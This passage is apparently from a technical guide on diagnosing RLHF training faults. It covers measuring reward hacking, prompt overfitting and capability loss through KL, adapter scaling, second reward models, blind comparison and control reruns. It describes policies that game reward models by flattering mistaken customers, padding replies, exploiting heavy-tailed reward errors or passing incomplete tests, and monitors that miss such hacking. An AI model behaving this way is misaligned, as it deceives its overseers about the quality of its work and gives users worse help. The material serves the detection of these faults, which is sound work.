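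Reading replies takes almost as little effort, and a language model can read far more of them than a person can. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking in coding tasks, and that held-out tests added very little. A judge will probably miss more reward hacking in RLHF, because a support reply that is slightly too agreeable is harder to recognise than a program with the expected test answers written into it.

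The easiest signal of capability loss to measure is the KL on unrelated prompts, which the developer can compute on answers that the reference model wrote before the run. Suppose it is 0.08 nats per token on algebra and 0.002 on translation. A fall in algebra scores alone would fit that pattern. If translation scores fell instead, the developer should check the answer format and chat template first, although a change to a few decisive tokens could also lower those scores.

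Comparing KL on training prompts and new prompts can also give some evidence of prompt overfitting. If the policy diverges by 0.10 nats per token on training prompts and 0.04 on new support prompts, it has learned to treat the training prompts differently. A large KL on both could come from either better replies or reward hacking.

#### Scaling the adapter

Another test is to multiply the finished adapter by a factor c between 0 and 1, which averages the weights from before and after RLHF, as Lin and colleagues did. The developer first merges any earlier supervised adapter into the frozen weights, then records reward and capability at several values of c.

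For small weight changes, simple approximations describe what to expect. If Δ is the full change to the weights and g is the gradient of the average reward, then

reward change ≈ c · (g · Δ)

KL ≈ ½ c² · ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. The KL has no term proportional to c because it is at its minimum, zero, when c = 0. Halving the adapter therefore halves the reward gain but cuts the KL to about a quarter. Damage to an old skill can follow the same square law if the starting model was near its best at that skill. RLHF often changes the weights too much for these formulas to be accurate, so the developer has to measure the curves.

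For run C, the invented results might be:

| c | Held-out proxy | Held-out gold | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.45 | +0.40 | −0.4 points |
| 0.5 | +0.80 | +0.75 | −1.5 points |
| 0.75 | +1.05 | +0.95 | −3.4 points |
| 1 | +1.15 | +1.00 | −6.0 points |

At c = 0.5, the adapter keeps three-quarters of the real improvement and does a quarter of the damage. Raising c from 0.75 to 1 barely improves the replies but accounts for 2.6 of the 6 points lost. In an over-optimised run such as A, gold reward might instead be +0.5 at c = 0.25, +0.7 at 0.5, +0.4 at 0.75 and −0.2 at 1. That would suggest that the policy moved in a useful direction and then went too far. If gold reward falls at every value of c, the full adapter's direction is probably bad from the start.

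Benchmark scores will recover as the adapter's scaling factor c approaches zero, whatever the fault, so only the shape of the curves is informative. A half-strength adapter also differs from a checkpoint saved halfway through training, because scaling shrinks everything in the adapter by the same proportion, whereas training may have taught the policy useful habits first and exploits later. If earlier checkpoints exist, the developer should test them too.

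#### A second reward model and blind comparison

A second reward model can substitute for gold reward at many checkpoints. It should be trained on different comparisons from different raters, preferably with a different base model, because reward models trained on the same data, such as those in an ensemble, may share errors. If, on new prompts, the training reward model's score rises by 1.7 and the second model's by only 0.2, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to the first model.

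The second model may also score responses by different criteria, especially if it was trained on general chat and the task is customer support. Before relying on it, the developer should check that its preferences match human judgments on a few hundred pairs, including pairs from late in the run. Keeping it out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable. According to preliminary experiments in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against one monitor sometimes makes a different one less accurate.

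Blind human comparison costs more but comes closest to measuring gold reward. Judges see the starting model's reply and the policy's reply to the same new prompt, in random order and without labels. If quality is normally distributed with the same spread for both models, the win rate converts into the units of the decomposition:

G_new = √2 · Φ⁻¹(win rate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A win rate of 76% corresponds to +1.0, and one of 44% to −0.2.

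Small declines take many judgements to detect. With 200 comparisons, a win rate of 44% is only about 1.7 standard errors below half, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly 540 comparisons. A more efficient approach is to use the second reward model to find the checkpoint where quality seems to peak, then collect human judgements at that checkpoint and the last one. Even with the labels hidden, judges can see how long a reply is, and those in a hurry may reward a long one for looking thorough. They should have time to check whether the advice would work.

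### Stress-testing the reward model

Another low-compute test examines the reward model without the policy. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, scores pairs of replies that differ in a single feature. One pair might have the same content at normal length and at three to four times that length. Other pairs contrast plain prose with headings and bullet points, or a hedged tone with an authoritative one. The library subtracts the neutral reply's score from the biased reply's score, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences.

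Suppose 30 pairs give an average difference of 0.6 for length, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standardised effect is 0.5, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 0.15 to 1.05. The library's documentation recommends at least 30 pairs per feature. Its default sets are too small for reliable claims, so the developer has to supply these pairs.

After finding a bias in the reward model, the developer still has to check whether the favored feature became more common in the policy's replies, because the policy may not be exploiting the bias. If tripling a reply's length adds 0.6 points to its score and the policy's replies have tripled in length, length could account for roughly 0.6 points of the gain.

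A more direct version of the test is to remove stock phrases and repetition from both the policy's replies and the starting model's, leave the advice intact, and score them again. If the policy's gain over the starting model falls from 1.7 to 0.4, most of the gain depended on presentation. But the edited text may score badly because it is unfamiliar to the reward model, and careless editing may remove something useful.

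*EST-PRM* (2026) applies this idea to process reward models, which score each reasoning step. It varies the structure of the reasoning while keeping the correctness of the final answer fixed, so any change in score comes from the structure. Both approaches find only the biases that somebody thought to test.

Published accuracy figures for stress tests need careful interpretation. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reported 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for a set of six detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments, with no language models. In January 2026 they revised the paper as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, which attributes the same two figures to a stress test. Neither figure reliably indicates how often such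 a test would be right about an RLHF run.

### Reruns that change one thing

A rerun can show whether changing a suspected cause removes the fault, but it may take as much compute as the original run. Testing six changes with three random seeds each would take 18 runs, so the developer should start with the change that the checkpoint tests point to and stop each run soon after the step where the fault first appeared.

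As in a β sweep, the developer should compare matched checkpoints. Here, they should be matched on held-out proxy reward, or on gold reward if the runs use different reward models.

The easiest useful test for prompt overfitting is to train on fewer prompts, which requires no new data. The developer can use 1,500 of the 3,000 training questions and keep the total number of responses the same. If the prompt gap grows from 1.2 to 1.7, the size of the dataset matters, and more questions would probably shrink the gap. Each question is also used twice as often in this rerun, so it can't separate the effect of less variety from the effect of more repetition. If the proxy–gold gap stays the same, the number of prompts probably has little to do with the reward model's errors.

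When testing for the cause of capability loss, the learning rate is a better setting to change first than the rank. If a run at a third of the learning rate reaches the same gold reward with half the drop in benchmark scores, the original steps were probably too large. When changing the rank, the developer should adjust α to keep the initial step size the same, or the rerun will change both rank and step size. If a rank-1 adapter shows the same prompt gap as a rank-16 adapter, spare capacity did not cause the gap.

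Full fine-tuning tests whether the adapter contributes to the capability loss. It needs its own, much lower learning rate. If full fine-tuning loses the same 6 points at the same gold reward, "adapter overfitting" is the wrong explanation. If it loses less, the cause may be a poorly chosen adapter scale or learning rate, and the developer should tune those before abandoning the adapter. Many projects that use adapters lack the memory for this test.

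#### Changing β and the reward model

A larger β restrains every fault at once, but its effect on quality can still be informative. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) show this with an experiment in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained policies with PPO on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 then compared the policies' replies with those of a policy trained with the researchers' own reward model, InfoRM, which compresses its representation of each reply to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences.

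On harmlessness prompts, the Llama2-7B policy trained on an ordinary reward model lost 63.6% of these comparisons and won 7.6%. With a KL penalty, it lost 34.9% and won 28.4%. On helpfulness prompts, the penalty made the policy slightly worse, raising its losses from 58.5% to 64.4%. Miao and colleagues found more reward hacking on harmlessness prompts, so the penalty helped where hacking was common and reduced quality somewhat elsewhere, a difference that an average over both prompt types would hide.

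In the same experiment, quality fell late in training with the ordinary reward model. Replacing that model with InfoRM eliminated the decline on helpfulness prompts and reduced it on harmlessness prompts, which points to the reward model as the main cause. GPT-4 judged quality throughout, so errors that it shares with the reward models would not show up.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead updates part of the reward model during RLHF, using the policy's internal activations. This raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark by 5.2–8.0%. But the updates treat the reply that the reward model already scores highest as the better one, so they could reinforce a preference for padding. New human comparisons are safer for a diagnostic rerun.

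Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest reward comparison in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A language model graded each response against written criteria, which is closer to RLHF than to automatic checking but doesn't involve a trained preference model. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO twice, once on the grader's normal score and once on that score plus a bonus of 0.5 for responses with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The bonus was the only difference between the runs, so they knew exactly which flaw they had introduced.

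After training on medical questions, the models scored as follows. HealthBench tests medical answers, and the other two benchmarks are more general:

| Model | HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for a blessing | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

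Two of the models that learned to exploit the bonus still beat the starting model on HealthBench, but the run without a bonus shows that reward hacking reduced their improvement by 3 to 4 points. A comparison with only the starting model would miss this loss and make them look like modest successes.

The general benchmarks were a poor guide to reward hacking. Arena-Hard hardly changed in three of the four trained models. WritingBench fell even without a bonus, so a drop in its score alone doesn't indicate reward hacking.

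### Finding when reward hacking began

Knowing when hacking began helps the developer choose a checkpoint to return to. During training, Wang and colleagues tracked the average difference between scores with and without the bonus, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the rewarded feature. They smoothed both measures over five steps and looked for the first step at which both were above set thresholds.

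They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the difference and from 15% to 30% for the share, and took the most common result as the onset. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. In one run, the 12 estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so reporting a single step can overstate how precisely the onset is known.

The two quantities overlap a great deal, because the difference in score is 0.5 times the share of all responses that received the bonus. A difference of 0.10 means that 20% of responses received it. The rule finds the point at which the feature becomes common, even if the score without the bonus is still rising. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the developer can't subtract the bonus, and would have to use human ratings or a second reward model instead and read replies to find the suspicious feature.

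Wang and colleagues found that features associated with good answers early in training tended to take hold sooner. They measured the association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. Self-praise, which was less common in successful responses (odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57), took more than 450 steps to take hold, while features with odds ratios near 1 took 68 to 116. In a support run, politeness or extra detail may therefore become an exploit early, while the replies are still improving for other reasons.

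Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It has access to the prompts, responses, grading criteria and total scores, but not to how each total divides into real score and bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, measures how common it is and narrows down when it spread. The best version was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Monitors that judged sampled steps one at a time missed hacking in three runs, and showing them the score didn't help. A developer reading replies by hand should likewise compare early and late ones.

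This comparison covered only runs in which hacking occurred, each with one planted flaw, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to predict hacking before it was common. They used coding tasks with automatically checkable rewards and deliberately incomplete tests. The pass rate reached 0.86 on those tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. At each checkpoint, they asked the policy whether a fixed set of solutions was correct and whether the incomplete tests would accept them. Answers that better distinguished correct solutions from ones the tests would accept predicted more hacking later. This method may not work as well in RLHF, where a policy could drift towards padding without being able to describe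 it.

### Looking for outliers

Miao and colleagues look for reward hacking in the reward model's internal representation of each reply. They first calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of this representation over the supervised model's replies. For a new reply with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

Mahalanobis distance, d, measures how far a reply is from the mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the supervised replies have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A reply 2 units from the mean has d² = 1 if it lies in the first direction, which is unremarkable, but d² = 16 if it lies in the second. A two-dimensional normal distribution would produce a value at least that large only about 0.03% of the time.

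Miao and colleagues flag replies that would occur less than 1% of the time and report the flagged share. In four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in PPO training, then rose sharply as hacking began. Replies that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were much farther from the mean than other replies.

The method depends on a special reward model. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacking. *InfoRM* (2024), the earlier version of this work, also acknowledges this limitation. A developer with a standard reward model therefore can't simply add this measure to an existing run.

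An outlier is also just an unusual reply, not necessarily a reward hack. A policy that learned a much better way to answer might produce many outliers, and one that exploited a habit already common in the supervised replies might produce few. GPT-4 applied a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the experiments provide little evidence about exploits that nobody has described. Some of the starting model's replies will exceed the threshold by chance, so the developer should first measure what share of a fresh set of its replies is flagged.

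### Faults and their signatures

The table gives the usual pattern for each fault alone. A run with two faults can show both patterns, and capability loss can accompany any of the other faults.

| Fault | Prompt gap | Proxy–gold gap | Second reward model | Benchmarks | Scaling the adapter from 0 to 1 | Most useful rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward over-optimisation | Small | Large, and gold falls as proxy rises | Rises less, or falls | Flat or falling | Gold may rise and then fall | New reward model |
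| Prompt overfitting | Large | Small on new prompts | Small rise on new prompts | Flat or falling | Prompt gap widens | Different number of prompts, or fewer passes |
| Capability loss | Small | Small | Rises with the first | Falling, with high KL on those tasks | Benchmarks may fall fastest near 1 | Lower learning rate |
| Unstable training | Small, because training reward falls too | Unclear | Falls | Falling suddenly | Unpredictable | Smaller steps |
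| Faulty evaluation | Small | Small | Rises with the first | Falling until the format or template is fixed | May change abruptly | None |

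## When the signals disagree

A real run may not match any row of that table. A policy can exploit its reward model while the measured KL stays near zero, and benchmark scores can rise when the reward carries no information. The developer then has to work out why the measurements differ and which one to rely on.

### Low KL, but a hacked reward

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).

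Suppose the error on the reference model's responses exceeds t with probability t⁻², for any t above 1. One response in a million then has an error above 1,000, and the average error of those responses is 2,000. If a policy raises their share to 1% and changes nothing else, its divergence from the reference is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats per response.

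The average reward rises by about 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 units. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL could add at most √(2 × 0.082) = 0.41 units.

A tighter KL limit wouldn't help, because the policy could use rarer and larger errors. Moving 0.001% of responses into the region above 1,000,000 also adds about 20 units, but increases the KL divergence by only 0.00015 nats. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the responses are no better on average than before.

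Blind comparison could easily miss this. A random sample of 200 replies from the first policy would contain about two extreme ones on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. Sorting the replies by reward and reading the highest-scoring ones would reveal the extreme ones immediately.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for text written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama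 of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

Training would also have to sample the extreme responses. In the worked case, a run of 240,000 responses has only about a 21% chance of producing one with an error above 1,000. GRPO's normalisation then limits the effect of any single response. In a group of eight, the largest advantage is √7, or about 2.6, however high the outlier scores. So although heavy tails are a proven possibility, they are an unlikely explanation for an ordinary run.

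Errors with light tails can still mislead if they depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1. Replies within 1 unit of the average receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other replies receive none. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a reply that scores 4 or more is over 500 times as likely to be within 1 unit of average quality as to have a quality of 4 or more.

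A more common reason for a low KL is that the exploit takes very little text. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, group flattery with padding and showy formatting as surface features that correlate with high scores but don't improve the answer. They argue that training favours these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

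Such habits also add little KL divergence. If a habit appears in a fraction p of the reference model's replies, a policy that shows it in every reply and otherwise writes the same way diverges from the reference by only −ln p nats per reply. If the reference opens 5% of its replies with a compliment, a policy that always does so diverges by 3.0 nats per reply, or 0.015 nats per token in a 200-token reply. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.06 reward units per reply.

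Agreeing with mistaken customers can add even less KL divergence. Suppose a tenth of the prompts contain a customer's mistake, and the policy agrees with it 90% of the time instead of 50%. If that choice depends on one word, the divergence is 0.368 nats on those prompts and 0.037 nats per reply overall, which nobody would notice in a log. When KL is low but careful judges find the replies worse, the developer should believe the judges, then count how often the suspected habit appears in early and late replies. For flattery, the count should cover only prompts in which the customer is wrong.

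### High KL, but good replies

A policy can also drift far from the reference without doing harm. Suppose it always makes the same choices on ten matters of style, such as spelling, greetings and the use of lists, and the reference would make each choice 10% of the time. The KL is 10 × ln 10 = 23 nats per reply. That is past the peak of the illustrative over-optimisation curve, but the advice in the replies may be unchanged. Sun and colleagues' adapters drifted much further without a penalty and won slightly more comparisons.

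To test whether style explains the drift, the developer can describe the new style in an instruction, add it to the reference model's prompt only, and measure the KL again on the same replies. If the KL falls from 23 nats to 4, most of the drift was a change of style that an instruction could have produced. The instruction might also request padding or flattery, so only a comparison of quality can show whether the change was good.

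The developer should also check how the drift is distributed across responses. In the policy that wrote the high-reward token sequence 1% of the time, the log-ratio was about −0.01 for 99% of responses and about 1,335 for the rest, so the mean of 13.35 nats was typical of neither group. A mean far above the median suggests a few very strange responses, whereas a change of style raises both the mean and the median. A sample of 200 responses could miss the rare sequence entirely and give a KL estimate of about −0.01.

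If judges find the replies at least as good as before, a high KL is a reason to test other skills, but not enough on its own to stop a run. Shenfeld et al. and Luo et al. disagree, however, about how well KL predicts forgetting.

### Steady benchmarks, but falling gold reward

General benchmarks rarely include the situations a policy has learned to exploit. On a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood, for example, the policy can't pad its answers and doesn't face customers who insist on a wrong answer. Steady scores are therefore good evidence about knowledge and reasoning but weak evidence about the quality of the support replies.

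A model can keep an ability but stop using it where an exploit earns more reward. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the gold pass rate fell to 0.12, and the share of hacks reached almost 0.65 by the end. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests but no more than 10% of the complete ones. Removing a few directions from the model's internal activations reduced hacking and largely preserved its coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved, so the model had probably not forgotten how to program.

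Beigi and colleagues also switched the reward during training. When they rewarded correct solutions, visible hacking declined, but the policy could still describe the flaws in the old tests. Hacking returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward. The experiment used coding tasks with automatic checks, but the result is a reason to keep testing for an old exploit after correcting a reward model mid-run.

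The developer can also add the suspected trigger to an ordinary benchmark. For flattery, each question could include a customer's mistaken guess. Suppose the starting model and the policy both score 70% on the original questions, but with the guesses added, the starting model falls to 66% and the policy to 52%. The policy can still answer the original questions as well as the starting model, but a mistaken guess leads it to a wrong answer much more often. If both models fall to 66%, the policy's problem on support questions probably has another cause.

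### Rising benchmarks, but an uninformative reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the usual check for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After 300 steps, it had gained:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
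|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identify one such habit, working through a problem by writing Python code, which the model can't run. Before training, 65% of answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the 21.4-point gain.

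Instructing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training, raising its score by 15 points. The same instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, because Llama had no such skill to bring out. Spurious rewards also failed to help most of the Llama and OLMo models the researchers trained.

It is less clear why random rewards favour an existing habit. PPO and GRPO stop raising a token's probability once it exceeds a fixed multiple of its old value. If the multiple is 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, called clipping, amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Their main runs without clipping didn't improve within 650 steps, though runs with other random seeds improved or got worse by chance.

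Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that clipping can't directly teach the model anything useful. Clipping does make the model's output less varied, but they find that this alone doesn't ensure better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks tested, so researchers still disagree about how much the effect depends on the model family.

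The benchmark may be part of the explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation shortcuts.

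Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on newly generated long arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains. But these problems differ from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new, and Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. Recall and a useful habit may both have contributed to the earlier gains.

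The starting score was probably too low as well. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most understated how well the untrained model could do. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction would often have raised its score, in some cases above that of the trained model. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the *Spurious Rewards* researchers report that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4%.

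A rising benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that the model is learning anything useful from the reward model. It can also hide a loss. If better formatting adds 10 points and forgetting removes 4, the developer sees a gain of 6. Testing the starting model with its best prompt removes much of this confusion.

The most direct test is a control run with shuffled rewards. The program scores the responses to each prompt as usual, then randomly reassigns the scores among them. This keeps the size and spread of the rewards but removes their information. If the benchmark rises by 8 points in the normal run and 6 in the shuffled one, only about 2 points depend on which responses the reward model scored higher. Each version needs several seeds because training on noise is erratic.

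### Memorised prompts, but better test scores

A policy can fit its training prompts too closely and still improve elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used automatically checkable rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, copied 128 times per batch with 8 answers per copy. With the best single problem, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

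Another problem that worked well asked for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The answer key gave 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 about 58% of the time and 12.8 about 6% of the time. Training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps, so the model had learned to give the less accurate answer almost every time. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks still rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540.

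After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses, the policy's written solutions to the training problem became gibberish in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate, so a developer who read only the training responses would have wrongly thought the model was ruined.

The decomposition showed a very large prompt gap, but it also showed a real gain on new prompts. The developer should use the score on new prompts, not the gap, to decide whether to keep a checkpoint.

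Much of this improvement may also have come from abilities the model already had. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some problems helped mainly by teaching the model to format its answers, and that better formatting also accounted for much of the gain from the full set. Rewarding varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points. The questions about contamination and the starting score apply here too.

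Other evidence suggests that the effect isn't limited to one benchmark. Training on a single mathematics problem raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to as much as 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from one carefully chosen mathematics problem. But Shao and colleagues often found no gain when they trained other model families on one example.

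This isn't evidence that a company could train on just a handful of support questions. Once every answer to a mathematics problem is correct, the reward stops changing the policy, but a learned reward model would keep changing it based on the same few questions.

### Two judges with the same bias

A second judge's agreement with the reward model is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems if both prefer the same irrelevant features. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of true quality, a preference for length that the second judge shares, and the reward model's own errors, all independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If training raises the reward by 3 units, each component accounts for 1 unit on average. The second judge's score then rises by 2 units on average, of which quality accounts for 1.

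The developer would see two-thirds of the gain confirmed, although only a third is real. Scores from ten more judges with the same preference would each rise by 2. Averaging them would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be twice the true gain.

Language-model judges are especially likely to share errors. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that when a language model supplies the training preferences, the reward inherits its biases and blind spots. If the same model, or a close relative, then compares the final replies, it may favour the features that the policy learned to exaggerate. Wang and colleagues also hypothesise that repeated rounds of training can make policies and judges converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

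To test whether length explains the gain, the developer can instruct one judge to prefer the shortest reply that solves the problem and another to prefer thorough explanations. If both favour the policy, length probably isn't the reason. If the win rate is 45% with the first judge and 76% with the second, most of the apparent gain depends on the judge's preference for detail.

This works only for a bias that the developer suspects. A more general check is to have an expert mark the advice in each reply as right or wrong, without comparing replies. If the judges prefer the policy in 76% of pairs but its advice is correct no more often than before, the preference must come from something other than correctness. That could be a real improvement, such as clearer wording, so the developer still has to decide whether it benefits customers.

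### More caution first, more hacking later

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a model closer to its reference during one stage of training can make it hack more in the next. Their setup is close to RLHF with an adapter. They trained adapters on Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β (0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). They then trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against the average score of three learned reward models, and used accuracy on the problems as the gold reward.

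To measure hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They summed this gap over the run, counting only the periods when it was positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing β.

These totals are weak evidence of hacking. The gap was negative most of the time, meaning accuracy was higher than reward on this scale. In the low-β run, it fell to about −3,000,000. This could happen if the starting accuracy was zero, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.00000012, turning an accuracy of 36% into about 3,000,000. Because the gap depends so heavily on its starting point, it can't show which run had the most hacking.

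The experiment also changed two things at once, because the KL penalty in the second stage was proportional to the β of the first, so the more cautious models later trained under a different penalty. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs. They give p < 0.05 for the relation between β and hacking, but three totals would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. As they acknowledge, their power-law curve fits perfectly because it has three free parameters and was fitted to three points.

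The proposed mechanism has problems too. The paper argues that a higher β makes the model's output less varied, but its proof derives the opposite. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the best policy's entropy is 0.58 nats at β = 1 and almost zero at β = 0.1. The measured entropies of the three models were nearly the same, between 0.81 and 0.82. The paper's conclusion attributes the hacking to greater distance from the reward models' training data, but the high-β model's responses were slightly closer to that data.

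The claim could still be true, since a penalty in one stage doesn't guarantee anything about the next. A better experiment would combine two values of β in the first stage with two independent values in the second, run each combination with three seeds, and plot the raw reward and accuracy for all 12 runs. Until someone does this, developers shouldn't treat this result as a reason to weaken the first-stage penalty.

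### Weighing the evidence

A direct measurement should count for more than an indirect one if the sample is large enough. Human ratings are better evidence than KL about the quality of support replies, and algebra scores are better evidence than KL about algebra ability. But if a couple of hundred comparisons show a slightly low human win rate while a second reward model shows a clear gain, the first step is to collect more ratings.

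A second signal adds evidence only if it can be wrong for different reasons than the first. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a run is hacked, then sees two warning signals, each four times as likely in a hacked run as in a healthy one. If the signals are independent, the chance rises to 80%. If the same increase in response length caused both, the second adds nothing and the chance is 50%.

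An average may hide a problem that affects 1% of replies, so the average should be broken down before anyone relies on it. Sorting the replies may make such a problem obvious. The most useful subsets to check are the highest-scoring replies, the prompts where an exploit would raise the reward, and the replies that drifted most.

To test what caused a change, a developer should make a comparison in which the supposed cause is absent. A gain credited to the reward model should be compared with a run that uses shuffled rewards, and a gain credited to training with the starting model given a good prompt. If the same change appears without the supposed cause, the developer should look for another explanation, even if the original one fits the curves well.
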